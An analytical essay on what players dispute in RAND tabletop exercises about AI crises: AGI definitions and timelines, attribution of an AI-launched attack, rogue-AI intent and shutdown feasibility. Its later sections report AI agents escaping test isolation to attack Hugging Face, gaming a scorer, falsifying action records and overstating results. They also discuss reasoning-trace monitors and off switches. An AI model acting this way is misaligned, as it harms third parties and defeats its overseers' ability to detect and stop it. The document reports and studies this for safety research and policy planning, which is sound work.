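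Much of this work is about training, where the person leading the debriefing usually knows what the participants should have done. Rudolph, Simon and colleagues (2008) describe a model for medical simulation based on more than 3,000 debriefings. The instructor notes a gap between what a clinician did and a set objective, tells the clinician about it, explores the "frames" and emotions behind it, and helps close the gap through discussion or teaching. A frame is roughly how the person understood the situation. For example, if a trainee gives a drug too late, the instructor asks what the trainee thought was wrong with the patient before correcting the mistake.

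A researcher running an exercise on an unprecedented AI crisis has no such objective to measure against, so only the step of exploring frames carries over. Trying to close the gap could destroy evidence of the disagreement. If the facilitator told the science adviser that real systems can't copy themselves that quickly, the adviser might give way, and the notes would show agreement where there had been a dispute. It is best for the facilitator to correct players only after the notetaker has recorded everyone's reasons. This adaptation is an inference from Rudolph and colleagues' model, which they designed for teaching clinicians.

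The evidence closest to policy exercises comes from *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises* (Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues, 2024), published in *Safety Science* in 2025. In this three-round Delphi study, 16 researchers and professionals identified 40 features of discussion-based exercises in the first round and reached consensus on 29 of them by the third. They agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and quality debriefing were critically important. They also agreed that neither fidelity, meaning how closely an exercise resembles a real crisis, nor the explicit use of decision-making tools was essential.

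This is expert opinion, which Wallace and colleagues used partly because exercise design is difficult to test experimentally. Parson's warning that Delphi panels may converge under pressure to conform also applies here. Wallace and colleagues were also studying organisational learning, and a ministry can learn a great deal from an exercise that leaves no usable record of what its officials assumed.

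The experts still disagreed about how much say the sponsor should have, how active the facilitator should be and how far to hold players accountable for their responses. All three matter for the study of disputes. A passive facilitator may never find out why two ministers disagree, while a very active one may suggest the reasons to them. Players who expect to answer for what they say may prepare better arguments, or may keep their doubts to themselves.

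RAND's format includes a short review at the end of the second turn, but Smith and colleagues don't report the players' answers separately. In two of the runs that also worked backwards from the crisis, players discussed the security and civil-rights problems of building shutdown switches into many networked products.

### Questions that turn a dispute into an assumption

When the defence minister says "we can stop this tonight" and the science adviser says "we'll never get there in time", neither has stated a testable assumption. Three questions can help draw one out. None has been tested directly in the research described here, though each has some support. It makes sense for players to write down their answers before anyone speaks, for the same reason that Mouat has them reveal their cards together.

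The debrief question with the best support is "What did you think the AI would do next?", because it explores the player's frame much as Rudolph and colleagues recommend. The defence minister might answer that the system would stay where it was, since it was only a program for balancing a grid. The science adviser might have expected it to detect the engineers' preparations and leave within the hour. Their dispute would then be about whether the system monitors threats to itself and how fast it can move. People who know how events turned out tend to misremember what they expected, which suggests that the best time to ask is at the end of the first turn, before players learn from the next briefing what the AI did.

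The question "What would change your mind?" follows from Parson's argument, based on experience but not tested, that players can identify the evidence that would settle their disagreement. The answer should be something people could observe, though this is also an inference. The science adviser might accept a trial in which engineers cut the power to an isolated copy of the system twenty times and it never tried to move. The defence minister might want a log of the system moving after an earlier threat. If a player says that nothing would change their mind, the facilitator should check whether the dispute is really about values.

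The remaining question is "Would you say the same outside your role?" Mouat asks players to step back from their roles to estimate the odds, which supports the principle, but using it as a debriefing question is an inference. The question is especially useful in RAND's exercises, where the roleplay is so light that a listener can't easily tell which opinions are the player's own. The person playing the defence minister might admit that a minister who had proposed the plan could hardly sound doubtful, and that their own estimate would have been 50 per cent. Replacing the minister's 90 with 50 lowers the group's median from 70 to 50.

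## What do players dispute about how capable AI is and how much time remains?

Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise had to advise the president about AI systems they could not examine. They responded first to China's $200 billion AGI programme, and then to an American company that wanted government support because its system had crossed a performance threshold the company equated with AGI.

RAND's accounts of the first turn differ on how players learn of the programme. Girven writes that China announces it, while Predd and colleagues write that US intelligence agencies report a decision by the Chinese Communist Party. A player could dismiss a public announcement as a bluff, but would need another reason to doubt a report of a secret decision, such as an unreliable informant.

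Predd and colleagues say that players "debated" what was holding AI companies back and how exactly the United States would be in danger if China reached AGI first. On other subjects, they describe how players' advice varied with their beliefs. They don't say how many players held each belief or whether people with opposite beliefs took part in the same run, so some of the differences may be between people who never argued with each other. The individual players and numbers in the examples below are invented.

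### Whether the technical claims are true

Players discussed the need to judge two claims. China's timetable implied that AGI was possible within a year, and the American company said it had already achieved it. Predd and colleagues' wording suggests that players shared the question of whether to believe these claims, but they may or may not have disagreed about the answer. Girven lists credible technical verification first among the themes common to the six runs.

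Whether players believe the company could change their advice. A commerce secretary who accepts the company's claim might want guards on its data centres that night, while an energy secretary who suspects it of exaggerating to win a subsidy might want government testers to examine the system first.

The two could also be disagreeing about different parts of the claim. One is whether the system really achieved the score, which testers could check by running it on new problems. The other is whether that score amounts to AGI. The energy secretary might accept every test result and still say that the company had built only an excellent programming system.

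The debate over bottlenecks is more clearly a factual dispute, and it led to specific recommendations. Players often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified opportunities to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Each remedy depends on an assumption about what AI companies lack. Looser energy rules help only if companies are short of electricity, and classified data helps only if they are short of good training data. If they mainly lack research ideas, none of the three would help much.

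A player's view of what is holding back AGI should also affect how they judge the Chinese programme, though Predd and colleagues don't draw this connection. A player who thinks American companies could reach AGI quickly with more money has reason to take China's $200 billion seriously, while one who thinks everybody is waiting for a scientific breakthrough should doubt the Chinese timetable and expect little from American subsidies. If a player dismisses China's plan in the first turn and recommends a similar one for the United States in the second, the facilitator should ask what makes the two cases different.

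### How the definition of AGI affects the time available

Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, and Predd and colleagues report that these estimates depended on how each player defined AGI. Smith and colleagues mention definitions based on AI matching people at every intellectual task or quickly surpassing them. RAND's researchers have used at least two others. RAND Europe (2025) sets a lower bar, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* refers to human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks.

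Suppose the treasury secretary has RAND Europe's definition in mind when the company makes its claim. The secretary expects businesses to take years to adopt the system, which leaves time for hearings and legislation. The defence secretary thinks of AGI as a system that will soon be far more capable than any person, and wants emergency powers by the weekend. They may have the same opinion of the system and seem to disagree about urgency only because they mean different things by "AGI". The facilitator could find out by asking both what they expect the system to do in six months that it can't do now.

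An economic definition doesn't always imply a slow response. Sytsma and colleagues report that players in nearly all of their 26 games warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, which could overwhelm existing safety nets. A treasury secretary who shared that fear might feel as rushed as the defence secretary.

Mitre and Predd call the threshold at which AI becomes AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", and argue that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and militaries regardless of when companies cross it. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI likewise wants to move beyond arguments about definitions. That makes sense for long-term planning, but players in the second turn of Two Moonshots can't just set those arguments aside, because the company's request depends on its claim to have reached AGI. They could instead ask whether the system can do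 particular things, such as break into a defended military network or run a laboratory without help. Those abilities are easier to test for, and each one suggests a different response.

### Whether being first gives a lasting advantage

Some players expected a first-mover advantage, meaning that a country would benefit from reaching AGI before its rivals. These players recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously the options that might help American AI development but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players in general wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

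Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written testimony that AGI might create the advantage through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). One possibility was AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that a country could attack first and leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind.

The value of reaching AGI first depends partly on how quickly engineers can turn it into a weapon. If the United States reaches AGI three months before China and its engineers need one month to build a cyberweapon with it, the United States will have the weapon for two months before China has AGI. If they need six months, China will have AGI before the American weapon is ready. Two players who agree about how powerful AGI is can therefore disagree about the value of being first, because they disagree about how fast engineers will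 work. That value also depends on whether China could steal the system, or protect its networks well enough to survive the attack.

Belief in a lasting advantage can be dangerous even if it is false. If Chinese leaders think the United States is about to gain a permanent lead, they may attack before that happens. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race driven by expectations of an overwhelming and enduring advantage poses serious risks to US national security. In a RAND model of the race, a country's choice to accelerate also depends on how it weighs the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risk.

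Frelinger and Mueller base their alternative on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate gives its enemy little reason to strike first. They want to deter conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American technological progress. A player who adopted this view could agree that China would gain a dangerous weapon by reaching AGI first, but still recommend funding backups and network defences before a faster race.

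### Whether falling behind China or losing human safety is worse

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

This apparent dispute about priorities could come from a factual disagreement. For example, three hypothetical players might all think that acceleration would raise the chance of the United States being first by 20 percentage points. If they count China being first as a loss of 1, each values acceleration at 0.2 before considering the danger to humanity.

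| Player | Added chance of a catastrophe for humanity | How much worse than China being first | Expected cost | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 point | 10 times | 0.1 | Accelerate |
| Y | 1 point | 50 times | 0.5 | Seek an understanding |
| Z | 5 points | 10 times | 0.5 | Seek an understanding |

X and Y agree about the facts and differ only in how bad they think a catastrophe would be. X and Z have the same priorities, but Z thinks acceleration is five times as dangerous. If research showed that acceleration added only 1 point of risk, Z would join X, but Y would do so only if the added risk were below 0.4 points. Predd and colleagues describe the two camps by what each emphasised, so a reader can't tell how many of the players who favoured an understanding were like Y and how many were like Z.

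The advice also depends on what China would do. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. If they are right, even a player who cared only about American interests could favour an agreement with China. But a player who accepts their argument might still want to accelerate for fear that China would secretly break the agreement. That fear rests on a factual assumption about whether inspectors could detect a hidden project, and has little to do with how much the player values humanity's future.

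*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same RAND researchers, treats human agency and stability among rival countries as interdependent rather than as alternatives. For example, a government that expects an attack at any moment may put AI in charge of decisions that people would make too slowly. If the two are interdependent, a player who wanted either one would also have a reason to protect the other, for instance by avoiding a race in order to keep people in control.

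### Cyber Surprise: a sudden Chinese lead

In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, players face a sudden Chinese lead in AI for cyber operations. RAND reported on the exercise in March 2026, after six runs. Like the Viral Uplift exercise on AI-generated viruses, Cyber Surprise concerns one dangerous ability, so players can discuss the threat without first agreeing on what counts as AGI.

Cyber Surprise is a useful comparison with Two Moonshots because its scenario already gives China the superior technology. A Two Moonshots player may doubt that AGI would give China any new weapon, while Cyber Surprise players must judge how large China's lead is, how long it will last and whether China intends to use it. Suppose the same officials played both exercises. If they argued bitterly over Two Moonshots but mostly agreed about Cyber Surprise, the definition of AGI probably caused much of the disagreement.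 If they argued just as much over Cyber Surprise, they probably disagreed about China or about how much risk to accept.

In Two Moonshots, players have to estimate how long China will take to reach AGI. In Cyber Surprise, China is already ahead, so the time that matters is how long the United States has to repair its defences before China attacks, or to catch up before the lead grows. Judging from the scenario, a player who thinks American companies are two months behind might recommend patience and urgent software repairs, while one who thinks they are two years behind might want to negotiate or disrupt the Chinese programme.

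### What measurements from late 2026 can settle

RAND ran Two Moonshots when there was less evidence about the pace of AI progress than there is now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR (November 2026) reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

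At that rate, the 12 months of the Chinese programme would be long enough for 27 hours to grow to about 270, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A player who thought that AI could not change much in a year would find that hard to defend today, at least for software. But players who accept METR's figures can still disagree about how much time remains. Suppose they define AGI as a system with a certain time horizon, H hours. The wait is then the doubling time multiplied by log₂(H ÷ 27), which gives these approximate results:

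| Time horizon that counts as AGI | Wait if it doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 2 months | 4 months |
| A working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 19 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 45 months |

If one player is thinking of AI that can do tasks that take a person a working week, and another of tasks that take a working year, their forecasts would be 20 months apart even if both trusted METR's doubling time. The measurement doesn't establish which definition to use, whether progress will continue at the same rate, whether AI is improving as fast at tasks unlike software, or how soon a system that succeeds half the time will be reliable enough for a government to depend on.

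The dispute over first-mover advantage depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries improve at METR's rate. American systems could then complete tasks about three times as long as Chinese systems could, but China would reach that level six months later. The gap would stay at six months unless one side's pace changed. If better AI sped up its developers' research, the leader could pull further ahead, and a short lead might become a lasting one.

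Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own AI progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview for *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

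Both statements could be true. AI might be doing a large share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, so progress continues at the same rate but would have slowed without AI. Or Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of more recent models. Outsiders would need to know how fast the same researchers would have progressed without AI to decide between these explanations. Players in the second turn of Two Moonshots have a similar problem, because they must judge a company's account of its own technology.

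An independent test gives the sceptics some support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so government testers have reason to run their own experiments rather than rely on a system's account of its work. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent one.

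Better measurements would help resolve X and Z's disagreement about how dangerous acceleration is more than X and Y's disagreement about how much a catastrophe matters. Faster progress could even make X and Y more certain of their opposite recommendations, because X would see less time to stay ahead of China and Y would see less time to reach an understanding with it.

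## What do players dispute about who acted and what the AI wants?

In Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, players know that their rival is China. In Robot Insurgency, they have to advise the president on the cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles before anyone knows who launched it. They don't learn until the second turn that AI agents acted on their own, for no known reason. Players therefore face questions about attribution (who caused the attack) in the first turn and about intent in the second.

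Fifty people played in the four runs that Smith and colleagues reported in October 2025:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
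| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and 11 of the 17 current or former officials played in the same run. The question of who acted came up in all four runs, so it was not limited to either group.

### Who launched the attack?

Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI were responsible, the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

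Smith and colleagues report that players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. That reason only rules out combining the first response with either of the other two. A player who couldn't decide between terrorists and a rogue AI would want to call Beijing either way. This implies, though Smith and colleagues don't say so, that policy towards China depended mainly on whether players thought China did it, not on whether they thought an AI did.

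It is less clear how far the players disagreed with one another. Their preferred responses differed widely depending on whom they suspected, but Smith and colleagues don't say how many suspected each attacker. Some statements were also conditional, so the players could have agreed on what to do if China were guilty and what to do if it were not, while all being equally unsure whether it was.

Players who disagreed may have differed over China's guilt or over which mistake would be worse. Suppose that confronting an innocent China would cause 90 units of harm and cooperating with a guilty one would cause 60. If p is the chance that China is guilty, the expected harm is (1 − p) × 90 from confrontation and p × 60 from cooperation, so confrontation is better only when p is above 0.6. A defence secretary who puts p at 0.7 and a secretary of state who puts it at 0.5 would therefore give opposite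 advice. Two players who both put p at 0.5 would also disagree if one of them thought that cooperating with a guilty China would cause 120 units of harm, because that player's threshold would be about 0.43.

With the same numbers and p = 0.5, cooperation is the better choice, with an expected loss of 30. Knowing the truth would remove that loss, so it makes sense to wait for a reliable attribution if the loss from the delay is less than 30. But fear of further attacks gave players a reason not to wait. They said uncertainty about these attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

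Some players who disagreed about attribution may also not have been contradicting each other, because "China" and "a rogue AI" can both be true. If a Chinese company's agents escaped during a test, one player could blame China and another a rogue AI, and both would have a point. Players asked for ways to find out who had made or owned the AI and, separately, whether the attack was an accident. A facilitator could similarly ask who built the AI, whether anyone ordered the attack, and whether anyone still controls the system.

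RAND's researchers have suggested future runs in which players can quickly analyse and attribute the attack. If those players still disagreed about how to treat China, uncertainty about the attacker could not fully explain their disagreement.

### Actions that suit every suspect

Players also looked for "no-regret" actions, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They identified three:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, such as command and communications systems
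- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

Measures that make sense whoever was responsible let a group do something useful while it waits for better evidence, but they can also hide a dispute. The defence secretary might want stronger military networks because China could strike again, while the secretary of state wants them because an AI could spread through them. Their disagreement would only become clear when someone asked what to tell Beijing.

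"No-regret" means only that players would not wish they had done something else after learning who the attacker was. The actions still have downsides, and each may help more against one suspect than another. Isolating a data centre could stop an AI that runs there, but would do less against foreign hackers who can work from somewhere else. Chinese leaders might also mistake a sudden effort to protect American military networks for preparation for war, which would make cooperation harder if the attacker turned out to be an AI. Players could therefore also reasonably dispute whether an action is really no-regret.

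### Three assumptions about what the AI wants

In the second turn, players had to judge the goals and "overall psychology" of an AI that did not communicate before they recommended a response. They said they needed to understand both better to communicate with it, but in all four runs they also looked for ways to attack it. Smith and colleagues don't report a split between players who wanted to talk and players who wanted to fight, and the same person may have wanted to prepare for both.

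The request for a psychological analysis could rest on three different assumptions. The distinction is an inference, and the examples are invented.

One assumption players may dispute is that the AI has stable goals. The energy secretary might think the agents are taking over factories to build more machines, and will still want to next month. The commerce secretary might think they are following instructions left over from a test, and will stop or do something else when they encounter something new. If the commerce secretary is right, even a careful profile of the AI's aims could be out of date by the time the president reads it.

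Another assumption is that people can infer the AI's goals from what it does. This is difficult even if the goals are stable, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. An AI might seize a factory because it wants robots, or because it wrongly believes that the factory controls the power supply it needs. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to capture and study copies of the AI, which could help to distinguish between these explanations. Investigators could put a copy in an artificial environment, change its beliefs about the factory, and see whether it still tries to seize the factory.

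The third is that people can bargain with the AI. The AI must want something they can give, believe that they will deliver it, and be able to keep its side of the agreement. A player could be certain that an AI wants to spread as widely as possible and therefore see no point in making it an offer. Bargaining is harder still with many agents, because one of them may have no power to commit the rest. Smith and colleagues describe the players' problem as understanding "a rogue AI agent", but the scenario involves many agents.

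### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Nine months after RAND published its account of Robot Insurgency, AI agents attacked a real company without any human telling them to. The attack was far smaller than the one in the exercise and killed nobody, but investigators faced similar questions about who was responsible and why.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the incident began. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but some of them found ways around both restrictions and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

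Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

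Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July, and its staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

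For five days, the public knew that the attacker was an AI agent but not whose it was. The answer would have fitted awkwardly into the Robot Insurgency players' list of suspects, because an American company had built and launched the agents, but nobody there had ordered the attack or, at first, known about it. A briefing settles the question in the exercise, whereas in July the public got the answer from the company responsible. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that what outsiders learn about the incident depends on voluntary disclosure.

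### What did the agents want?

The investigators had a great advantage over players in Robot Insurgency because they could read the agents' reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Even so, the two accounts emphasise different motives. OpenAI calls agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

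To study motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
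| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI systems had to label each agent with one main motive, they labelled about 60% with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or records. These figures are uncertain because the researchers had no time to check the labels carefully and found the two leading motives hard to tell apart. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, which had supplied about 5% of the agents and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

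The two accounts differ partly in emphasis. OpenAI also describes agents that already had the correct answer but continued the attack because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Anyone trying to infer the agents' goals from their actions alone would have had to guess that the agents were acting on a false belief.

Outsiders could still learn something from the agents' behaviour. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, an analysis of files the agents left in public, notes that they gave their attack scripts descriptive names. Its authors thought this more typical of a hacking competition than of a real attack, and they were roughly right, since the agents were taking a hacking test. But the authors already knew that OpenAI was involved, and they could not tell from the names whether the agents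 were after answers or the scorer.

The incident also casts doubt on the assumption that "the AI" has stable goals, because goals differed between agents and changed over time. OpenAI reports that agents adopted goals from one another, and some stopped working on their own tasks to gain access and information for the group. One recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours beforehand, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Others refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical".

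*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites research in which language models endorsed conflicting positions depending on whom they were dealing with, and interprets this as a lack of coherent overall objectives. A player who agreed might expect a rogue AI to state different aims to different negotiators.

There is less evidence about bargaining. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered to help another in return for the same help. Agents could also restrain each other. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. No agent tried to alert a human to the hacking, and the researchers found only three to six that considered it. A player who thinks people could bargain with a rogue AI can therefore cite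 small agreements that agents made and kept with each other, but no agreement between an agent and a person.

### Exercise 006: what counts as proof of intent?

The Long Game Project, a consultancy that Epstein founded, turned the July incident into Exercise 006, which is about what investigators could prove afterwards. It has seven roles: the company whose agents attacked, its competitors, the platform they broke into, a regulator, investigators, sceptics and the AI agents that come next. The exercise lasts six turns, each representing a month.

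The designers varied what the characters would accept as proof of the agents' intentions. In some games the agents' reasoning traces were enough, in some only behaviour counted, and in some a trace counted only if a second source supported it. Epstein's nine games include three under each standard, with different dice rolls. He later gave the same nine games to other adjudicators.

Under the original rules, the games produced four findings:

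- In all nine, the characters adopted a condition on releasing future agents.
- In eight, the investigators named a weakness they shared with the sceptics: reasoning traces may not show why an AI acted.
- In six, the next generation of agents took up its predecessors' work.
- In three, the lab let outside investigators examine a phase of the incident that it had kept in-house.

The second finding matters most for disputes about intent. An investigator may quote a trace as proof that an agent meant to cheat, and a sceptic may quote a harmless-sounding trace in the agent's defence. Both assume that the trace describes the agent's real reasons, so if traces are unreliable, neither has made a case.

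However, these games are not evidence of what anyone believes, because every character followed a fixed script. The investigators raised the weakness because the designers had written that move for them, and "eight of nine" is the number of games in which the dice roll for it succeeded. Real investigators and sceptics might never have agreed that they shared this problem.

The last finding has a parallel in the real incident. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to events up to 13 July. There was still no independent account of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems when the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours compiled its timeline, *'Warning shots' for AI*.

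The exercise's three standards also help judge the real evidence. By the first standard, traces show that some agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Counting only behaviour depends on having an accurate record of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained falsified records of some actions. All the cases they found were small tests, and the falsification seemed aimed at fooling the automated scorer, not human readers. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, so in this incident that reasoning was in one respect less exposed to tampering than the record of their actions.

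The third standard requires a second source. Wijk and colleagues used the message board and traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is good evidence of who wrote the messages but weaker evidence of why, because the same agent produced both the private trace and the public message and could have given the same mistaken explanation in each.

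### Do reasoning traces show why a model acted?

Recent research supports the weakness named in exercise 006, but it doesn't show that traces are useless. Much of the confusion comes from treating different properties as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four:

- **Visibility:** people can read the trace.
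- **Faithfulness:** the trace reflects the computation inside the model.
- **Localisability:** researchers can isolate a compact mechanism that causes the behaviour.
- **Monitorability:** a person or program checking the model can detect the behaviour of interest.

Researchers tested three models whose internal workings they could examine, and found that success on one property did not guarantee success on another. In a study of security vulnerabilities, they found signs that a model represented relevant information internally and that this influenced its output, but a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than one that always guessed the more common category. In a second study, on factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell when a model had changed its answer, but seven different analyses failed to isolate a compact cause.

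Reasoning traces can also be misleading about when a model settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) covers nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. The models often settled on an answer at a different point from the one their traces suggested. Most commonly, the trace continued to show reasoning after the model had already settled. These were fairly small models, so the size of the effect could be different in the strongest systems.

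A model's reasoning trace may reveal deception openly or make it sound innocent. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes one trace in which a model planned a cover story for information it was hiding, and another in which it presented the concealment as offering "a different perspective". A monitor searching for admissions would probably catch the first and miss the second. The faithfulness of traces also varies greatly with the model and the kind of hint it is given, according to earlier work cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

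Other evidence is more favourable. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cites findings that models can omit the true causes of their decisions, but also that their explanations help predict what they do. OpenAI did not run its reasoning-trace monitors on the July tests, but it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

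Two players could accept all this evidence and still disagree about whether to trust a rogue AI's traces, because they need the traces for different purposes. A homeland security secretary who needs warning of the next attack can use traces that predict the AI's behaviour, even if they leave out some of its causes. A secretary of state who hopes to negotiate needs to know what the AI would accept and whether it would keep an agreement, and traces that only predict its next move may not be enough for that.

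## What do players dispute about whether AI can be controlled?

Even if the Robot Insurgency players had known from the start that AI agents launched the attack, they would still have had to tell the president how to stop them. A government can switch off the machines an AI runs on, pressure its developer, limit who can obtain a model, or require a person to approve what the AI does. Players in several exercises doubted whether these measures would work.

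### Which machines could a government switch off?

In all four Robot Insurgency runs, players questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of robots, drones, water controls and other computer-run equipment. Smith and colleagues don't report any player arguing that it could, so the players probably shared this doubt rather than disagreeing about it.

Players gave several reasons for doubting that the government could switch off equipment when it wanted to. It would need to know what equipment is in use across the country. It would also need help at short notice from the private companies that own most of the equipment and the foreign companies that made some of it. A machine under an attacker's control might ignore a remote command, so some players thought off switches would have to be physically built into the equipment.

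Players wanted to disconnect the riskiest systems first but didn't know which those were. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which covers whole industries such as energy and health care, and asked for something more detailed. Even with a detailed list, players who favoured a targeted shutdown might still have disagreed about the order. One might have disconnected a city's water controls first because they are easy to attack, and another might have left them until last because people need water.

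Players were also unsure how much harm their own emergency measures would do. They wanted shutdown plans that avoided catastrophic effects on residents, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. Backups would make a shutdown less harmful and help the country recover from the attack, so a player who opposed a shutdown might reasonably support one after hospitals had tested their generators.

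By the second turn, the agents had spread so widely that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. Players in one run said the AI had probably compromised much of the telephone and internet network. If so, a shutdown order might never reach the people who had to carry it out.

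### Why a fast off switch doesn't reach every copy

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described the company's own off switch, a central system that tracks its research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) says that other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the training job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all requests that depend on it.

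A Robot Insurgency player who doubted that anyone could stop an AI quickly would have to take this into account. But the 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitoring system has decided to intervene, and detecting a problem and deciding to act can take much longer. In July, OpenAI's staff needed a day to connect the unusual activity they had detected with the break-in at Hugging Face. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, attributes the new system to an AI that got around its restrictions and an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

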